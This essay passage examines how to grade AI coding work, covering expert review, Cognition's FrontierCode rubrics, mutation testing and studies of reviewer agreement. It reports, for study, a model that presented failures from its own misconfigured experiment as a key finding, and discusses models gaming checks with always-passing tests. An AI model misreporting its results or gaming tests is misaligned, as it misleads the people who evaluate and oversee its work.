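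Experts may decide not to accept work as it stands even when it meets most of the items on a rubric. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders used a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as a failure, because the items a model meets may be the easy ones and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had handed it in.

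One fault they describe shows what a knowledgeable reader adds. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment ran and the report described its results, so a reader had to understand the experiment's purpose to see that the finding came from a mistake in the set-up.

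In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported a further round with newer models. Epoch again tested six models, and again none met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, but when staff graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings in their own results. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing the reviewer with a model.

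The scores reflect Epoch's own standards on a handful of tasks, most of which are not programming, so they may not carry over to a bank or a games studio. Defenders of expert review see the local standard as an advantage. Epoch wanted to know whether it could hand over its own work, and in one case it could. Fable 5.1 made a basic type of chart acceptably on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and partly automated the step.

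### Explanations and advice

The case for review by a human expert is strongest when an answer contains no code to run. For example, a correct explanation of why HumanEval's median solution crashes on an empty list is that the code treats a length of zero as even. An explanation that said "odd" instead would be wrong despite sharing nearly every word with the correct one, while a correct explanation in different wording might share very few. Advice is even harder to grade, because whether to use a certain library depends on what the asker is building.

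In a well-known early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) examined whether ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions were correct, consistent, comprehensive and concise. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% to be verbose. These figures are for the ChatGPT of 2023 and are no guide to the error rate of a current model.

The other half of the study, which tested readers, is less dated. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time because the answers were comprehensive and well written, but they overlooked the misinformation in them 39% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who wants experts to reward clarity, since clear writing can make a false statement easier to believe. Defenders of expert review can reply that reviewing an answer is a different task from saying whether you prefer it. The researchers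 found the errors by examining the answers for correctness, and a protocol can require reviewers to do the same, for example by checking each factual claim before they score the style. Kabir and colleagues did not test whether this would reduce the share of misinformation that readers overlooked.

Wang and colleagues compared human scores with automated ones on code summaries, which are short explanations of what a function does. Their two human evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. The best text comparison, ROUGE-L, had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human score. It measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The best language-model judge had a correlation of 0.26. Many answers explained the code step by step instead of summarising it, and Wang and colleagues suspect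 that the language-model judges did not detect this. Text comparison gave those answers lower scores, but it did the same to good summaries that were worded differently from the reference.

This evidence is limited in two ways. The judges were models from 2024, and the best of them came close to human level on another task, translating code between languages, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.86 between the two human evaluators. The evaluators could also see the reference answer as they scored, which may have made their scores more similar.

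Part of the problem was that many of the reference summaries were incorrect. They came from CodeXGLUE, a collection of coding tasks that takes its reference summaries from the documentation developers wrote for their own functions. The developers wrote this documentation for colleagues and didn't expect it to be used for grading. Wang and colleagues discovered the errors in preliminary experiments, though they don't report what percentage of the summaries were wrong. They chose new examples, required each reference to be at least 15 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and examined every example by hand. Without this check, an accurate summary would have lost marks for differing from an inaccurate reference, and the scores would not have revealed the mistake.

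### Cost and speed

One objection to expert review is that it takes too long. Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks make 1,980 per model, which would take about a year of full-time work at an hour each. Patwardhan and colleagues list the expense among the limitations of GDPval. Volunteers are cheaper but hard to find. One of the posts advertising Szych and Schwerk's survey had over 50,000 views, but only ten people filled in the form.

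One reply is that nobody has to review everything. At fifteen minutes each, a random sample of 400 of the responses to DeepSWE takes 100 hours to review instead of about 9,000, and gives the share of acceptable answers to within about five percentage points at 95% confidence, because the margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049

The size of the whole collection hardly affects the sample's margin of error. But the sample gives only one overall figure, so comparing twenty models at the same precision would take twenty samples. It also doesn't show which of the unread answers are correct, so it suits a researcher who wants an average better than a developer who wants to know about a particular change.

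On most serious software projects, somebody already reads each change before it goes in, whether a person or a model wrote it. Developers who use that review as a grade only need extra time to write down the verdict.

Reference implementations also take human time, which must be spent before the first answer can be graded. Szych and Schwerk needed a complete hand-written program, plus test scripts, for a single assignment. Suppose that writing and testing a reference takes eight hours and reviewing one answer takes fifteen minutes. Up to 32 answers, review takes no more time than building the reference. A reference would therefore save a lot of time on a benchmark that grades thousands of answers to the same question. But most questions people ask a coding assistant are about their own code at that moment and get only one answer, so review would usually be faster.

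## The case for having experts write and audit the checks

A skilled reviewer needs as long for the thousandth answer to a question as for the first. A reference implementation can grade any number of answers, but it comes with accidental behaviour, such as the crash on an empty list in HumanEval's median solution. Some people accept both objections and conclude that neither one reviewer's verdict nor one working solution should count as the truth. They propose that experts write their judgement down as criteria and tests, that other people look for flaws in them, and that a program then applies the resulting checks to every answer.

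For the median problem, an expert would correct the wrong example in the docstring, decide that the question doesn't specify a result for the empty list, and keep that input out of the tests. They would also add some long lists to catch a sorting routine that fails on more than seven elements. This might take an afternoon, and nobody would have to repeat the work for later answers.

### How FrontierCode grades an answer

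*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 coding tasks made in this way. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A maintainer could review 160 answers in 40 hours, at fifteen minutes each. Cognition runs each model five times per task at every reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem, so 160 answers cover 32 combinations of model and setting. Beyond that point, writing the task takes less time than reviewing every answer by hand. If a proper review takes an hour, that point comes after eight combinations.

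The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The model also receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

Each task has a rubric, and the maintainer marks every criterion in it as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a fault for which they would refuse to merge the change, such as a wrong result, poor performance or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover matters like readability. Lu and colleagues describe the score as a weighted aggregate of the criteria that an answer meets. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. As a share of the total weight, the score is then

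score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ if the answer meets every blocker, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a rubric has four blockers with a weight of 2 and four non-blockers with a weight of 1. An answer that meets all the blockers and one non-blocker scores 9/12, or 75%. An answer that meets three blockers and all the non-blockers scores 0 for missing one blocker, although it meets 10/12 of the rubric by weight. This is much like real projects, where tidy code doesn't make up for lost data. But the score then depends heavily on which criteria the maintainer marks as blockers.

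Ordinary tests check how the answer behaves, and shell commands build the project and run its style checks. The rest of the grading uses less conventional methods.

Maintainers often expect a change to come with its own tests, and a model could meet that expectation by writing a test that always passes. FrontierCode therefore runs the model's tests on the original code and requires them to fail. This works best for bug fixes. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the original code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing useful.

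A rubric can also limit the scope of a change by listing files that the model may not touch, capping the number of changed lines, and having a language model judge whether the edits stay within, say, a single function. These limits catch a model that fixes one line but also rewrites the module around it. But a line cap set too close to the length of the reference would also reject a correct fix that needs more lines.

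Hidden tests can reject a correct answer for naming a function differently from the reference. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found many tests that rejected correct answers. To address this, Datacurve tests only observable behaviour in DeepSWE. Cognition instead built a tool called mutagent, in which a language model edits the tests or the answer's code before the tests run, so that details like names and error messages match.

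Running the adapted tests is safer than asking a language model whether the answer looks right, because the verdict still depends on running code. But a model that can edit an expected error message can also edit an expected value, and one that can patch the answer might fix a bug in it. Either mistake could make a wrong answer pass. Lu and colleagues don't report how often mutagent makes a bad edit.

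### Trying to break the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a solution they know is wrong or incomplete, as a lazy or hostile programmer might. If they succeed, the rubric has a gap. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. For the median problem, the wrong solution might look up stored results for the five test lists, and the correct one might find the middle element without sorting.

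An author who has misread the question will probably carry the misreading into both solutions, so other people have to check the task too. Cognition uses Devin to come up with further ways to game the rubric. An experienced contributor reviews each task over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher does a final review. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves. Of these steps, this seems the most useful for finding unclear instructions, because the researcher has to work from the prompt as the model does.

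Unlike plain tests, a rubric can give two working answers different scores, so it also needs a check that the better answer scores higher. The rubric's author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, and sees whether the rubric separates them.

### The LOG_WARNING example

Lu and colleagues show one task from jsonschema, a C++ project, in which the model must "Encapsulate all warning logs" in a new function called LOG_WARNING. The function must add the prefix "warning:" itself and print to standard error, the output channel for warnings and errors, whether or not the user has asked for detailed output. The model must then use the function for every warning message in the codebase.

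The maintainers wanted each multi-line warning written as a single call to `LOG_WARNING`, with all the lines chained to it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used `LOG_WARNING` for the first line and wrote the rest to `std::cerr`, which is standard error in C++. The user sees the same text from both versions, so differential testing would never find an input on which their output differs. But the single-call criterion is a blocker, so the answer scores zero.

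The objection to Claude's version is that if someone later rewrites LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

Whether the specification contains this criterion depends on how one reads two phrases. To a programmer, encapsulating something means the rest of the code no longer relies on how it works, but Claude's code does rely on it at every multi-line warning. The task also includes using the function for every warning message, and the later lines are part of the message. However, Claude's code satisfies all three listed requirements, and every "warning:" prefix now comes from the new function. Multi-line messages aren't in the description, so a contributor could reasonably think the job is to replace the prefix wherever it occurs.

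The maintainers' reading is better, but the zero is harder to defend. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a comment, the contributor would make the fix in a few minutes, and the change would be merged. FrontierCode has no second round, so this answer gets the same score as one that doesn't compile. That score is right for a developer who wants to merge changes without editing them, but it would mislead one who wants to know whether the model can solve the problem.

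### The 81% figure

Cognition has a commercial stake in how people see FrontierCode. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises one of the company's coding models with a FrontierCode score within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's, at 64% lower cost.

Near the top of their post, Lu and colleagues claim an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, where a false positive is a wrongly accepted answer. Further down, they give 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications, including wrong rejections, and compare against "other leading benchmarks". These claims are not equivalent. Suppose a benchmark wrongly accepts 20 answers and wrongly rejects 20 others. Cutting the wrong acceptances by 81% leaves about 4, but if the wrong rejections stay at 20, the total falls from 40 to 24, a reduction of only 40%.

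The only method the post gives for either version is "analysis of agent trajectories", the step-by-step records of what the models did. It does not explain how many records the team examined, who decided that a verdict was wrong, or what standard they used. The choice of standard could change the result. FrontierCode was right to reject Claude's LOG_WARNING answer under the maintainers' criteria, but that was a false rejection if only behaviour counts. Given the work that went into the rubrics, it's plausible that FrontierCode makes fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but so far the only evidence for the size of the difference is Cognition's own claim.

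### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder version. It uses 55% more projects and adds security patches and performance work. The tasks have 43% more blockers, and the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1.

Many of the stricter criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning conditions the prompt doesn't state but a model could infer from it and the code. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program when a parallel part has the same bug, and the rubric requires the model to fix both. Most maintainers would probably want that. But this requirement is in tension with the limits on scope, and a model that looks for related bugs has to guess how far the maintainer would want it to go.

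In 80% of tasks, the reference solution now differs from the code that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. SWE-bench treats the merged change as the gold patch, while FrontierCode treats it more like a draft. Some tasks combine several merged changes or start from a free-form request, so the 80% is not an error rate. But Cognition reports that its audits frequently found subtle edge cases in the merged code. In one case, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in that code, and the team reported it to the project after a human review.

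Cognition scored eight models on both versions, taking each at its best reasoning effort:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
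| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Some of the drop between versions comes from the scoring rule. If a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them on 60% of attempts when there are ten, but on only 49% when there are fourteen. So a score of 45% doesn't mean more than half of the model's work is useless.

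The table also helps show whether Cognition has tuned its model to its own benchmark. SWE-2, which Cognition made by training Kimi K3 further, falls from third place to sixth. But if that training had exploited quirks of the 1.1 tasks, SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on the new tasks, and it went from 5.8 points to 6.2. SWE-2 could still fit the company's taste more broadly. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, say that Cognition has been refining its principles of good software engineering both in FrontierCode and in training its models.

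### Testing the tests

*FrontierCode* doesn't show how its audits affected the grades. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) does, for a benchmark of much smaller Python tasks with reference solutions of about 20 lines.

A team wrote 188 tasks, each with a description, a reference solution and tests. A team member who had not written the tasks then audited every one, looking for errors in the reference solution, required behaviour that the description did not mention, and wrong solutions that would pass the tests. Detailed records exist for the first 138 tasks, and 87 of those had at least one defect. In 59 tasks, the auditor demonstrated a wrong solution that passed the tests. In 28, the tests required something that the description did not state, and in seven, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. The team dropped three tasks as beyond repair and fixed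 the other defective ones, leaving 185.

They then graded 1,890 stored model answers with the tests from before and after the audit. The verdict changed for 170 answers, or 9.0%. 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. That makes sense, because a test that no correct answer can pass, or one that catches nothing, affects every model and hides real differences between them. However, the models had answered the repaired descriptions, so some of the 87 may have failed the old tests because the question had changed since those tests were written.

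An auditor can only try the wrong solutions they think of, so Siddeeq and colleagues also used mutation testing. In this method, a program makes small changes to a reference solution and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If a mutant passes every test, the tests have missed the change. For example, a mutant of the median function might subtract the two middle values instead of adding them. A test with the list 6, 5 would catch this change because the mutant would return −0.5 instead of 5.5.

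The 185 references produced 4,008 mutants. The full sets of tests caught 82.6% of them, and the hidden tests, which alone decide the grade, caught 74.8%. Some of the uncaught mutants may behave exactly like the original code, in which case no test could catch them. For example, the median function checks whether the list's length leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, and a mutant that checked for a remainder of at least 1 would behave identically. Siddeeq and colleagues did not remove such mutants, so they treat both percentages as lower bounds.

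Mutation testing protects against false acceptance but not false rejection. It treats the reference as correct, so adding a test that requires the median function to crash on an empty list could never lower the mutation score, even though the test would reject permitted answers. Someone still has to check the tests against the question.

### Whose criteria, and who can check them

Written criteria reflect the taste of whoever wrote them. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), an unsigned commentary, argues that Cognition's procedure moves the decision about what counts as good code from one annotator to a group of maintainers and researchers, but that the decision is still just as subjective. Other maintainers might have made the LOG_WARNING criterion a non-blocker.

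Defenders can grant that and still prefer the rubric. A reviewer who rejects a change on instinct is applying taste too, but a written criterion is easier to dispute than an instinct and applies to every model alike. Maintainers also have authority over their own projects, because they decide what goes in. But they can't supply a general measure of good code, so FrontierCode may rank models in the wrong order for a team with different habits.

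The rubric may also miss part of the maintainer's own judgement. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any change that satisfies the criteria. One could test this by showing maintainers passing answers without the scores and asking whether they would merge them. METR has run a study like that on answers to another benchmark, but Lu and colleagues report none for theirs.

FrontierCode generally uses ordinary tests for correctness, but a language model reads the change and scores it for qualities such as readability and sound design. One member of the team guessed, in an online discussion, that the model scores about 60% of the criteria. The evidence on language models as judges is mixed, as Wang and colleagues found with code summaries. Narrow criteria should help, because "Does this change duplicate an existing function?" is easier to judge reliably than "Is this good code?"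 It should also help that a maintainer has checked the wording. Still, a sceptic would most want to know how often the model's verdicts match the maintainers', and Lu and colleagues publish no figure for this.

Outsiders can't provide a second measurement because Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private. The company is concerned that if the tasks were public, later models could learn the solutions in training. It has opened the evaluation to companies that make models, but their models are the ones being graded. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page isn't a second measurement either, because its scores come from Cognition's own leaderboard.

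Because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell how much of a change in scores between versions came from the grading. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks in June 2026, and a month later Pan and colleagues listed it at 46.5% on the same part of version 1.1. That 12-point rise is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the eight models in the 1.1 column above.

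Siddeeq and colleagues, by contrast, released their tasks, tests and stored answers. Readers can rerun the tests behind any of the 170 changed verdicts, but model developers can also include all 185 solutions in their training data.

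## How far do expert reviewers agree?

An expert's verdict on an answer is useful to others only if another expert would probably reach the same one. Researchers have measured expert agreement on student programs, bug fixes, code summaries and benchmark tasks, and their results range from chance level to a kappa above 0.8. Many fall below 0.667, the lowest alpha at which Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, recommended drawing even tentative conclusions.

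### Students grading a Java assignment

Some of the lowest agreement figures come from *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024), in which 28 students at King's College London graded coursework from a first-year Java course. The graders ranged from third-year undergraduates to doctoral students, and all considered themselves proficient in Java. Most had never graded before, which is common among teaching assistants. They worked in seven groups of four. Each group had its own 40 submissions, which all four members graded.

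The coursework was to extend a simulation of foxes and rabbits to at least five species. Some predators had to compete for food, and some animals had to behave differently at different times of day. Students could add extras such as weather or disease. The graders all used the rubric the course had used for years, and gave each submission four letter grades, from A++ to F, for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation.

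Alpha averaged 0.22 for correctness, 0.10 for elegance, and 0.05 for both readability and documentation. When alpha is this close to zero, two people's grades for the same submission differ about as much as grades for different submissions. The most consistent group reached only 0.45 for correctness.

These numbers are low partly because most of the submissions were good, which lowers alpha as it does kappa. Only about a tenth got less than a B−. Messer and colleagues therefore also calculated Gwet's AC2, a measure designed for such cases, which averaged about 0.6 for each criterion. So the graders often gave grades in the same part of the scale, but did not agree on which submissions were better.

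Four graders gave one program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. It completed all the basic tasks and some of the extras, but it opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. The two strict graders objected to the windows, while the two lenient ones gave more weight to the extras. The rubric could support either view. A program earns an A if it works as described and includes some extras, a C if it violates minor details, and a D if it goes wrong on some inputs. The rubric doesn't specify how much a bug should lower the grade of a student who did extra work.

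The researchers also tested whether graders agreed with themselves. Each grader's second batch of 20 included one submission from the first batch, and 22 of the 28 graders did not notice. Only one of those 22 gave it the same four grades again, but this is a strict test, because a grader with an even chance of repeating each grade would repeat all four only one time in 16. The average change, which is more informative, was 1.8 steps for correctness on a scale of 14 grades, or slightly less than the distance from A− to B, and between 1.25 and 1.6 steps for the other criteria. Despite these changes, 24 of the 28 said afterwards that they had graded consistently. Each grader saw only one repeat, so the estimates of their consistency are rough.

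These graders were not experts, so they may have agreed less than experts would. But they could all program, and those with up to a year's grading experience agreed no better than beginners. Too few had graded for longer to show how more experience would affect agreement.

### Engineers judging bug fixes at Google

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied more experienced reviewers and a narrower task. Google runs tools called sanitizers on its code to detect bugs such as reading a variable that was never set. Three of the researchers judged 52 machine-written patches for five such bugs. All the patches made the failing test from the bug report pass, so the raters had to decide whether each was also a valid fix.

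Each rater read the bug report and the reference fix, wrote a rubric for each bug, and marked each of the 52 patches as valid or invalid. The raters then judged the same patches again with a colleague's rubric. After studying their disagreements, they wrote a shared rubric for each bug. Three people new to the study then applied the shared rubrics to the same patches.

| Verdicts compared | Kappa |
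|---|---|
| Three raters, each using their own rubrics | 0.31 |
| One rater using their own rubrics, then a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters using the same rubrics | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new raters using the shared rubrics | 0.66 |

The middle two rows show that two reviewers using the same rubrics agreed with each other more than one reviewer agreed with their own earlier grades after changing rubrics. In this study, the written criteria affected the verdict more than the choice of reviewer did.

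The 0.66 probably overstates agreement. It covers only five bugs, and the researchers wrote the shared rubrics after discussing their disagreements about these same patches, so they knew which points the rubrics had to cover.

A larger trial used 115 patches for 48 bugs. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug, and developers corrected the drafts. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly to remove requirements that a good fix did not need to meet. Three raters, again from among the paper's authors, then judged each patch independently. They were unanimous on 81 patches and divided on 34, with an alpha of 0.60. The researchers sorted the 34 by cause:

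- In 15 cases, a rater had overlooked a requirement in the rubric.
- In nine, the raters disagreed about whether to accept unnecessary changes.
- In eight, the rubric was unclear, incomplete or contradictory.
- In two, they disagreed about whether the code worked or caused new problems.

The raters settled all 34 disputed patches by discussion, and Shi and colleagues compared the final verdicts with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had judged the patches using the same rubrics. The model's kappa with the human verdict was 0.75 on the unanimous patches and 0.57 on the full set. Their figures imply that it matched the final verdict on 71 of the 81 unanimous patches but did little better than chance on the disputed ones, where the human reviewers most needed help, matching only 19 of 34. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and a current one might do better.

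The rubrics did help the model. Its kappa on the full set was 0.39 when it had the reference fix to compare with instead of a rubric. This supports the proposal to have experts write the criteria and a machine apply them, although the human verdicts came from the paper's authors, who had used the same rubrics.

### When a shared rubric helps

Messer's graders hardly agreed even though they shared a rubric, but Shi's new raters agreed fairly well using shared rubrics. This is probably because Messer's student rubric was general and Shi's Google rubrics were specific. The student rubric uses phrases like "unnecessarily complex" that could apply to any program, while an example Google rubric specifies which variable the patch must set, to what value, and in which file.

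The studies differ in other ways too. The students gave whole programs one of 14 grades, while the Google raters gave bug fixes a yes or no. One of the students' programs, of about median size, had 1,345 lines. A specific rubric also wasn't enough on its own to make raters agree closely. In the first round at Google, each rater wrote their own rubric for the particular bug, and kappa was only 0.31 because the rubrics differed.

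Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, tested specificity more directly, though with language models as the graders. They compared how well the models' marks matched human marks under a general rubric and under one written for the question. The specific rubric raised kappa from 0.16 to 0.65 on 150 answers to algorithm problems, but only from 0.51 to 0.55 on 80 answers to an exam in object-oriented programming.

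The difference probably depends on how many good answers a question allows. The exam gave students starter code and step-by-step instructions, and the grading model also had a reference solution that showed roughly what to expect. The algorithm problems allowed more approaches. For example, to check whether two words are anagrams, a student can count the letters in each word or sort both words and compare them, and the specific rubric has a separate marking scheme for each approach.

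The comparison is biased towards the specific rubric, because two people had used it to agree on the human marks. It shows that a model given a detailed rubric can reproduce the marks of people who used the same rubric, but not that those marks were right or that two people marking separately would have agreed on them.

A general rubric can also work well. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had nine people rate 1,163 short summaries of what a function does, using the same five-point scales for every function. Three people rated each summary. Agreement (alpha) on how well the content matched the code was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. It was between 0.56 and 0.62 for conciseness and ease of understanding.

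In an earlier study, 226 developers rated a collection of summaries, and their content ratings had an alpha of only about 0.2. Crupi and colleagues credit their own higher agreement to guidelines that explain what each score means. For example, a summary that is easy to read but may need some knowledge of the subject gets a 4 for understanding. But the two studies also used different raters and summaries. Crupi's summaries came from the original developers and from five models of very different strength, and raters agree more easily on how to rank summaries when the quality varies than when all of them are good.

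A narrow question may work as well as a rubric. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches from the repair tools of the time, asking only whether each patch behaved the same as the reference fix. Five developers judged each patch, and alpha was 0.73. All five gave the same verdict on 62% of the patches, and most of the other patches had at least one "I don't know".

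Raw agreement can be even higher but less informative when every patch under review has already been labelled correct. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), participants also compared patches with reference fixes and were unanimous on 153 of 174 (88%). But the repair tools' developers had already labelled all 174 correct, and 151 of the 153 unanimous verdicts confirmed that label. Participants would have been unanimous on all 174 if they had called every patch correct.

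*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports much less agreement on a broader question. Seven software engineering researchers reviewed 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection similar to SWE-bench, with two reviewers for each task. They judged whether the issue was clear enough to solve and whether the tests would accept reasonable solutions, using the scales that OpenAI's annotators had applied to SWE-bench. They practised for a week beforehand and met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. Even so, weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from about zero to 0.39 for the tests. Oliva and colleagues calculated similar values for OpenAI's own labels, just over 0.2 for clarity and 0.41 for the tests.

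Le's developers answered one question about a reference fix they could see. Oliva's reviewers had to imagine the reasonable solutions to a problem in someone else's project, then decide whether the tests would accept enough of them. Both groups had a shared instruction, but Oliva's reviewers had to decide far more for themselves.

However, a narrower question can rule out correct fixes. Reviewers answering Le's question must say "no" to a correct fix if it behaves differently from the reference. Similarly, Google's example rubric requires the programmer to set the missing value where the variable is declared, although setting it in the constructors, the code that runs when an object is created, would also fix the bug. Reviewers who follow the rubric will agree to reject that fix. The rule may be sensible, but their agreement comes from following it and is not evidence that the fix is wrong.

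### Mistakes, readings and standards

Reviewers can disagree for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose two reviewers disagree about a function that returns the median of a list. One may have made a mistake, such as missing that the code never sorts the list. They may both understand the code but read the specification differently, so that one thinks it requires an error for an empty list and the other thinks it leaves that case open. Or they may agree on what the code does and what the question requires but apply different standards, so that only one would reject a correct function for being hard to read.

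The 34 disputed patches at Google give a rough idea of how common each cause is. Half of the disputes look like mistakes, with 15 involving overlooked requirements and two about whether the code worked. Another eight came from different readings of unclear rubrics, and nine were about standards, namely whether a change was necessary. Mistakes had this large a share even though the raters were engineers working from rubric checklists. Without the rubrics, differences in interpretation and standards would probably have caused a larger share of the disputes, because the rubrics were meant to settle such questions in advance.

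The repeated submission in the King's College study helps to isolate mistakes, because when a grader gives the same program a different grade a few weeks later, the change can't come from a difference between two people's standards. The grader's standard may have drifted as they saw more submissions, but much of the change is probably due to inattention or guesswork. Another submission got two Fs, an A and an A+ because it did not compile for some graders. The researchers had accidentally added extra files while removing students' names, and some graders may not have followed the instruction to delete them.

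Reviewers also make more mistakes when they don't know the project. Oliva's reviewers agreed more about tests in the first week, when many of the tasks came from pydantic, a project they had already discussed in depth. Agreement about tests was lowest in the fourth week, when they worked on SQLGlot, which they knew less well. They had set aside up to two hours to learn each new project, but concluded that this could not replace the knowledge of people who work on it.

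Experts who know the material still apply different standards. One of the exam answers in Pathak's study would not compile because it begins by creating a list in a way that Java does not allow. The graders gave it eight marks out of nine because they marked the logic of each step separately. Under the King's College rubric, a program that doesn't run gets an F for correctness. Both rules make sense for a teacher, but a developer who needs working code would prefer the second. Maintainers also disagree with each other. Those who reviewed gold patches for METR accepted 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all.

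### What a majority vote can fix

A common response to disagreement is to ask more people and take the majority verdict. Suppose that three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and a panel of five would be right about 94%. Using a panel is an effective way to correct independent mistakes, as long as each reviewer is right more often than not.

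Suppose that the wording of one question in ten misleads every reviewer into the same wrong verdict. If each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, they must be right on eight-ninths of the other questions. A majority of three is then right on 96.6% of those questions, or 86.9% of the whole set. Adding reviewers brings the figure closer to 90% but never above it, because every reviewer is wrong on the misleading questions. If only some reviewers misread a question, the majority verdict will reflect the most common reading, which may still not be what the asker meant, so asking the person who wrote the question would be quicker and more reliable.

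Voting does even less to resolve differences in standards. Suppose that 60% of a project's maintainers would reject a patch because it also tidies up unrelated code, and 40% would accept it. A panel of three picked at random would reject it 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The 40% have not made a mistake, so the larger panel only shows more reliably which standard is more common.

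Even unanimous reviewers can be wrong. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a team at Zhejiang University collected human judgements of benchmark tasks and kept only those on which all the annotators agreed. They still had to remove errors from the remaining labels by hand.

The same problem limits what consistency can show about automated graders. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about a codebase, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the rubric items. It was far more consistent than the students at King's College. Different models also agreed well, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.84 for the two pairs compared. *SWE Atlas* attributes this agreement to small, self-contained rubric items.

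A single final label does not show how far reviewers agreed. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend recording how reviewers reached a verdict, including disagreements and cases that remained uncertain. A reader could then tell a patch that every reviewer accepted from one that passed by two votes to one, and see whether the dissenter had found a bug or disliked the style.

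### How to find out which cause matters most

None of these studies can show how much each cause contributes to disagreement among experts. Messer and colleagues repeated a submission, but their graders were students. Shi and colleagues recorded reasons, but their raters had not written the code and may have lacked some context. Oliva and colleagues studied reviewers who mostly came from outside the projects, and had no group of maintainers for comparison.

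A better study would have specialists and generalists review the same answers more than once, without knowing who or what wrote them. For example, three maintainers and three skilled outsiders could each review 100 answers to questions about the maintainers' project. They would write down their reasons before seeing anyone else's verdict. A few weeks later, each would review 25 of the answers again with the labels changed.

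If reviewers disagree mainly because they make mistakes, they will contradict their own earlier verdicts almost as often as they contradict each other. Expert review would then need more reviewers or more time per answer, but it could still reach correct verdicts. If reviewers disagree mainly because they read the question differently, each will mostly repeat their own verdicts, but they will cite different requirements from one another in their written reasons. If knowledge of the project settles what the question means, maintainers should also agree with one another more than outsiders do. It would then make sense to pay for specialists, or to have them clarify the question before anyone answers it.

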